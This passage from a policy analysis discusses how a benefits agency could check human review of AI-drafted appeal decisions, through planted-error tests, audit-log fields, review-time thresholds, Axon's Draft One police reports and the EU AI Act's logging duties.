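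The tool may help some adjudicators more than others. Two adjudicators reported that it often suggested topics they would have missed. The raters strongly preferred the work these two did with the tool, and a gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. The result is promising, but it comes from two people whom the researchers grouped by the adjudicators' survey answers.

Stanford RegLab's *Arnold Ventures Features RegLab's Work in Colorado* (2026) reports that the pilot has since won a national award, but the award doesn't make the pilot's results apply to drafted rulings. An adjudicator can quickly check four or five questions and send more if they miss the packer's text message. A draft ruling proposes an answer, and once the referee signs it, the packer has to appeal to correct a mistake. Nevada could still copy the pilot's design, using rulings in place of questions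 and blinded re-decisions in place of preferences.

A study comparing referees who have drafts with referees who write alone would still need planted errors to measure how many wrong drafts the referees catch. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, referees who write alone get 6% of cases wrong, and referees with drafts get 4% wrong. The referees with drafts do better, but if they introduced no errors of their own, they caught only a fifth of the wrong drafts.

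### Reviewers who know they are being tested

The improvement in Colorado is a reason to be cautious about any announced test. A referee who knows that this week's drafts contain planted errors will look for them, so her catch rate this week may be a poor guide to her rate in an ordinary week.

This makes low scores more convincing than high ones. If referees catch 40% of planted errors while they know that someone is watching, they probably don't do much better on a busy Friday. A score of 90% might only show what they can do when they try. (The reasoning isn't airtight, since people may also try less hard in an exercise where nothing depends on the answer. That could apply to the physicians and their fictitious patients.)

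Airports avoid much of this problem by testing screeners continuously. Screeners know that a fake image could appear in any bag, so any extra care the test produces becomes part of their normal work. An agency that planted errors all year would likewise measure something close to normal practice, and would probably improve it.

Permanent testing may also give reviewers false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners see threats only through TIP, they may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. A referee could likewise become less careful after learning that her draft had no planted error, or after finding the planted error and assuming it was the only error. The agency should therefore tell her nothing about planted errors until she has signed the decision.

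### Live cases and closed ones

A public agency that plants an error in a live appeal deliberately puts a false statement into a document that determines whether somebody gets paid. If referees catch 45 of 60 planted errors, they sign decisions containing the other 15. The agency has a duty to intercept those decisions before the parties receive them.

Removing a planted error is easy at an airport, because the fake gun exists only on the screen and the screener has to examine the image again without it. Removing a false sentence from a draft decision may not be enough, because the referee may have based her reasons on it or come to believe it. The agency would have to hold every tested decision, including those in which the referee seems to have caught the error, then give her the clean draft and have her review the case again. In Nevada, all of this would have to happen within the 30 days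 allowed for a decision.

Interception can also fail. If an agency plants 500 errors a year, referees miss a quarter of them, and interception catches 99% of those missed, about one false statement a year will reach a claimant in a signed decision. Appealing to a Nevada court might not help her, since the limits on reviewing a referee's findings would presumably also apply to a fact the agency invented.

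Closed cases avoid the risk entirely, since the parties have had their decisions and nobody's payment depends on the exercise. The Colorado trial used them for both groups. The price is some realism. A Nevada referee would know at once that she hadn't held the hearing, so the agency couldn't slip closed appeals into her normal work unnoticed. Listening to a recording is also a poor substitute for having questioned the packer in person, so the test might underestimate what she catches in her own cases. Giving her an old case of her own would solve that but create another problem, because she might remember how she decided it. (The Colorado researchers excluded claims that any of the eight had originally handled.)

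Agencies whose officials decide on paper have an easier option. They can plant errors in closed files, change the dates, put the files in the ordinary queue, and remove them after the official signs. The official can't tell these files from live cases, and no claimant is waiting for the result, but each one takes time that could have gone to a real claimant.

Closed cases are still the better place for Nevada to start. Even an imprecise estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch in old appeals would be far more than DETR has published so far. Planting errors in live appeals would be hard to defend before trying closed ones.

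## The audit logs these measures require

An agency can test its referees with planted errors on closed cases at any time, but most of the other measures work only if it kept the right records when it made its decisions. If it deletes a draft, nobody can reconstruct what the referee changed. Running the model again won't recover the draft, because a language model can write two different decisions from the same file. The agency therefore needs an audit log, a time-stamped record of what the system produced and what each person did with it, starting with its first live case.

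### Which records each measure needs

| Measure | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Edit distance and edit rate | The untouched first draft, every regenerated version, the final decision |
| Share of drafts substantively revised | The same texts, with the time and author of each edit |
| Outcome-change rate | The draft's proposed outcome and the final outcome, each in its own field |
| Draft error rate | The proposed outcome, model version and prompt, and a link to any quality review |
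| Catch rate | All of the above, plus the type and place of any planted error |
| Comparison of adjudicators | The adjudicator's identity and how the agency assigned the case |
| Reversal rate | The signature date and a link to any appeal, with its result and grounds |
| Review time and document access | When the adjudicator opened the draft and each exhibit, and when they signed |

The log needs a separate field for the proposed outcome, including "approve" or "deny", the amount and the dates, so that a program doesn't have to extract them from the draft's prose. The tool can fill in this field as it writes the draft. Someone should still check a sample of entries against the drafts, because the tool could enter "deny" and then write a draft that makes an award.

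The prompt here means everything the model received. In a system like Nevada's, that includes the agency's standing instructions, the passages the software retrieved from the legal database, the hearing transcript and the exhibits.

The log needs little storage. An 1,800-word draft takes up about 11 kilobytes, so ten versions of each of 10,000 decisions would fit in little more than a gigabyte. Getting the data from a vendor may be harder than storing it. In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor could supply edit rates for only about an eighth of the notes, so an agency should require the log in its contract and keep its own copy.

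### One appeal in the log

Suppose the tool writes an 1,800-word draft in the packer's appeal and the software forgets to give it one of the exhibits. The log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:00 | System assigns the appeal | Referee 14, by random draw |
| 18 May, 14:05 | Tool writes draft 1 | Model version 3.2, standard prompt, transcript, exhibits 1–5; outcome: deny |
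| 19 May, 09:10 | Referee opens draft 1 | |
| 09:19 | Referee opens exhibit 6 | The supervisor's text message |
| 09:22 | Referee writes a new prompt | Asks the tool to take exhibit 6 into account |
| 09:24 | Tool writes draft 2 | Model version 3.2, transcript, exhibits 1–6; outcome: allow |
| 09:33 | Referee edits draft 2 | 14 words in the findings |
| 09:36 | Referee signs | Outcome: allow |
| 9 June | Employer appeals | |
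| 2 September | Higher body upholds the decision | |

The referee spent 26 minutes on the case and turned a wrongful denial into an award. With one field missing, the agency could reach a very different view of her work:

| Missing field | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Draft 1 | The edit rate is 0.8% and the outcome-change rate counts no change |
| Proposed outcome | Nobody can compute the outcome-change rate without reading both drafts |
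| Prompt and exhibits supplied | The agency blames the model for overlooking a message it never received |
| Author of each edit | The catch rate may credit the referee with a colleague's correction |
| Documents opened | Nothing shows that she checked the message itself |
| Signature time | Nobody can calculate how long the review took |
| Case assignment | A comparison of referees can't allow for a supervisor who hands out the hard cases |
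| Link to the appeal | The agency can't count reversals by model version |

Losing the first draft does the most harm, because the comparison would then start from the second draft and a careful review would look like rubber-stamping.

If the agency had both drafts but not the prompt the referee entered between them, it couldn't tell whether the referee had pointed out a missing exhibit or told the tool to find for the claimant.

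### Review time and documents opened

A referee reading at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult, would take 7.5 minutes to read an 1,800-word draft, not counting any time spent on the evidence.

A DETR spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the process. After reading an 1,800-word draft once, a referee would have 2.5 to 22.5 minutes left, enough to read roughly 600 to 5,400 words of evidence. That may be enough for three clocking-in records and a text message. But a five-hour hearing at 150 spoken words a minute produces a 45,000-word transcript, which takes more than three hours to read. The referee would then have to rely on her memory of the hearing and search the transcript for particular passages.

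By the agency's estimate, the tool may not save time in simple cases. Officials told the newspaper that the process without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. At the low end of both that range and the estimated review time, reviewing a draft would take a referee as long as the whole task used to, so the tool saves her time only if she reviews faster than the agency expects. State senator Skip Daly doubted the promised efficiency for much the same reason. In long cases, the tool could save time even if the review takes half an hour.

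No one outside DETR can tell how long referees actually take, because the agency has published only an estimate, not measurements. Using internal figures from the American health insurer Cigna, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

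Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and declined to explain further. But 1.2 seconds is too little time to open and read a medical file.

Even without a timer, the number of decisions can set an upper limit on average review time. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had an average of about 9.5 seconds per claim.

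Nevada's estimated review time is 500 to 1,500 times Cigna's average, and a Nevada referee also hears the case herself. Cigna's doctors were also approving the results of a matching rule rather than a reasoned ruling. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how strong the evidence from very short review times can be.

An agency that wants to flag impossibly quick reviews should set a threshold that allows for very fast readers. For an 1,800-word draft, it could exclude 400 words of standard text and assume a reading speed of 600 words a minute, two and a half times the ordinary speed. The remaining 1,400 words would still take 2 minutes and 20 seconds. A referee who signs after 40 seconds has not read the draft, unless she read it in an earlier session or on paper. The software should add up the time from all her sessions, and before drawing conclusions, a supervisor should ask whether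 she read a printed copy.

The agency should also look at individual decisions instead of averages. If a referee spends 40 minutes on each of ten drafts and one minute on each of the other forty, her average is 8.8 minutes. That is longer than an ordinary reader needs to read 1,800 words, yet she can't have read the forty drafts she spent a minute on.

Long times prove much less. A referee can open a draft, go to lunch and sign it when she comes back. Software can stop counting time after a few minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, but it would then also stop while a referee reads a printed exhibit.

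Records of which documents a referee opened help show whether he checked a draft, particularly when he signed it unchanged. If two referees each signed fifty drafts without changing a word, their edit rates are identical. But if one opened the exhibits in 48 of the cases and the other in three, the agency has some evidence of who checked the drafts. The second referee may have remembered the hearings well, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if his decisions often omit exhibits that neither he nor the tool opened.

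The log should record how long each exhibit stayed open, because a referee can open a document without reading it. Anyone can click through six exhibits in ten seconds, and referees will probably start doing so if the agency counts clicks. The agency should treat even viewing time as a reason to look closer, not as a score.

The planted-error tests could help the agency interpret these review times. If referees catch 80% of missing exhibits when they spend at least ten minutes on a case and 30% when they spend less than five, the agency has reason to worry about reviews under five minutes. If the catch rate is the same in both groups, time is a poor indicator of care in that office. Hard cases take longer and their errors may be harder to spot, so the agency would have to compare short and long reviews of the same test cases.

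### Police reports and their missing first drafts

Some American police departments already use Draft One, a tool from the police equipment company Axon that illustrates what happens without a log. It writes a report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer edits the text and signs a statement that he has reviewed it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, examined public records and Axon's manuals and concluded that nobody could check whether officers edit the drafts, because the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", since the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors' offices.

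According to EFF, Draft One's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. A department could use these entries to count how often one officer used the tool, but not to compute an edit rate. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't list the reports that began as AI drafts. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports of its own because they carried a disclosure that staff could search for.

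Axon has since changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes an optional feature, off by default, that retains the original draft. The guide still lists the feature as coming in December 2025, so that passage seems out of date. The guide also describes a department-wide usage report, which EFF had not found in the earlier documentation.

A department that turns the feature on can compare the first draft with the final report, but several fields are still missing. The system doesn't save edited versions, so an auditor can't see who changed what and when. It records whether the officer dictated or typed anything before the tool wrote the draft, but not the content. If the draft contains a false statement, the auditor may be unable to tell whether it came from the model or the officer.

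Departments can block Draft One for certain kinds of incident, and its log records the incident type with every request. If an officer asks for a draft about a violent crime, is blocked, and tries again with "informational report", the log records both attempts. A benefits agency could log requests in the same way to detect a referee who keeps regenerating a draft until the outcome changes.

Draft One also has two optional safeguards against careless signing. The first lets a department require or recommend that officers change 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. Axon counts moving words around as a change, so an officer can meet the quota without correcting anything.

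The second safeguard is a setting that inserts deliberate errors, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. One of the guide's examples concerns a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which is much easier to spot than a realistic mistake. The setting also can't produce a useful catch rate, because the software blocks a report until every planted error is gone, so every submitted report scores 100%. To learn anything from the setting, a department would need to know how many officers tried to submit a report with planted errors still in it, but the audit entries that the guide lists don't include failed attempts.

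Under California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency must keep the first AI draft of a report, and an audit trail, for as long as it keeps the official report. The trail must identify the person who used the AI and any audio or video footage that the AI used, according to the Los Angeles County sheriff's department's summary, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025) records that the bill became law on 10 October 2025.

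According to the legislative digest (California Legislature, 2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep all drafts. If an officer regenerates the report, an investigator with only the first and last versions can measure the total change but can't separate the officer's corrections from the model's changes on a second attempt. The records kept under the final law are still enough to calculate an edit rate and hand-code substantive revisions, and no published rule seems to require as much of benefits agencies.

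The law also appears to have influenced the software. EFF had warned that Draft One could not comply with the bill, and Axon now presents its retention feature as support for new legislation. Axon could apparently compare drafts with submitted reports before then, at a time when, by EFF's account, police chiefs had no first drafts to examine. Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated June, described a programme in which a language model makes this comparison and summarises the corrections, deletions and additions.

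An audit log should record the style rules applied to drafts as well as the name of the model. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a planned feature that will let Draft One learn a department's preferred style from pairs of drafts and finished reports, keeping the rules that appear in more than 60% of the pairs. Officers should then need to make fewer edits. If a benefits agency used such a feature, its edit rate could fall even if its referees reviewed drafts just as attentively as before. To notice this, an auditor would have to know which style rules were active on which date.

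### What the EU AI Act requires agencies to log

Besides human oversight, the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Article 12 says such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after the sale and to monitoring by the organisation using the system. The provider (under Article 19) and the organisation using the system (under Article 26) must each retain the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

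These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postponed the obligations in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include all three articles, to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. A benefits agency that launched a drafting tool now could have until 2 August 2030, because Article 111 gives public authorities until then to make a high-risk system comply if they were already using it before the duties began to apply.

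It is doubtful whether the articles cover human edits. Article 12 is about events in the system's operation. Its only detailed list of what a log must contain, which includes the people who verified the results, applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A benefits agency could argue that it complies if its log shows that the tool ran at 14:05, used version 3.2 and reported no fault. If the referee copies the draft into a separate program and edits it there, the tool's automatic log will not record her changes.

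Article 26 does not expressly require an agency to keep the first draft or the edits, but a regulator might be persuaded that its other duties imply this. Organisations must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, and it is hard to monitor a drafting tool without knowing how often people correct it.

Six months may also be too short. The tool wrote the packer's first draft on 18 May, so the minimum would run out on 18 November. That would cover the employer's appeal, which ended in September, but if the employer then went to court, the hearing could easily come after the agency had deleted the log. An "appropriate" period should arguably last until nobody can appeal, but an agency that wants a rule it can't misread should copy California's and keep the log for as long as it keeps the decision.

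### Privilege, independence and privacy

An agency's lawyers may object that a log exposes how officials reach their decisions. In the United States, the deliberative process privilege often lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice written before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly to each other. How far the privilege covers text from a language model seems unsettled. The risk of publication doesn't make a model's draft less frank, so this justification is weak for the first draft. It is stronger for the referee's prompts and edits, which can reveal that she doubted a witness or considered a theory she later dropped.

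However, the privilege concerns who may see a record, so it is not a reason to avoid creating one. An agency can keep its drafts confidential and still calculate how often its referees revise them.

Another obstacle is the rule that courts should not probe an official's mental processes. It comes from a dispute about fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. Opponents of the fees then questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he had studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said that he should never have been questioned about this. The usual exception to the rule requires a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

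Under the two rulings, the packer's referee has to consider the evidence, but she probably can't question him about whether he did. She could argue that a log is different from testimony because it records when he opened a file, not what he thought. A court might answer that she is still asking whether he considered the evidence. Proof that he signed her decision 40 seconds after first opening it would give her a better chance of meeting the exception, but she would struggle to get that proof without the log.

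The *Morgan* rule restricts questions from litigants in court. It does not stop an agency, or an auditor with a legal right of access, from examining the agency's work. If courts will rarely examine how a referee reviewed a draft, that is a reason for the agency or an auditor to do it.

Referees may fear that their managers would use the log to discourage disagreement with the tool, which would threaten their independence more directly than a journalist's request for records. Timing data can also be used to encourage hasty review. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared cases.

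Publishing figures only for a whole office would protect individual referees, but it could also hide one who doesn't check the evidence. Suppose 20 referees sign the same number of decisions, and 19 of them open the exhibits in 90% of their cases while the other never does. The office figure is 85.5%, which looks healthy. It would be better to publish office totals and give the individual records to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could decide cases afresh, talk to referees whose figures look odd, and report serious problems under rules the agency had set in advance. Line managers would not receive rankings of referees by speed or by agreement with the tool.

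The log should also stay narrow, recording when a referee opened the draft and exhibits but not webcam footage or every keystroke. Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation* describes two laws signed on 30 September 2026 that set useful limits. One bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone solely on the output of an automated system, and requires a person to corroborate the output if the employer primarily relies on it. The other generally bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions. A rule like the first would suit review logs because a suspiciously short review may have an innocent explanation that only the referee can give.

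Claimants have privacy interests too, since a full log stores their testimony, medical details and earnings in several drafts. Nevada's contract prevents Google from accessing personally identifiable information and from using confidential transcript data for other purposes, according to American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024). The Nevada Independent reported that the state will also control the encryption keys. An agency can limit the added risk by storing the log with the case file, under the same access rules, and by recording exhibit numbers instead of copying the exhibits' contents. It also has to be careful about publishing small totals, because if an office announces that it changed one outcome in March, a former employer may be able to work out whose case it was.

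Privacy is a poor reason to keep the log from the claimant herself, because most of the sensitive information in it is hers. Colorado's proposed rules would not give claimants the log, but Duane Morris reports that anyone who receives an adverse decision that an AI tool materially influenced would get a notice within 30 days. The notice would describe the relative roles of the tool and the human reviewers, and an agency without an audit log could describe only the roles it intended them to have.
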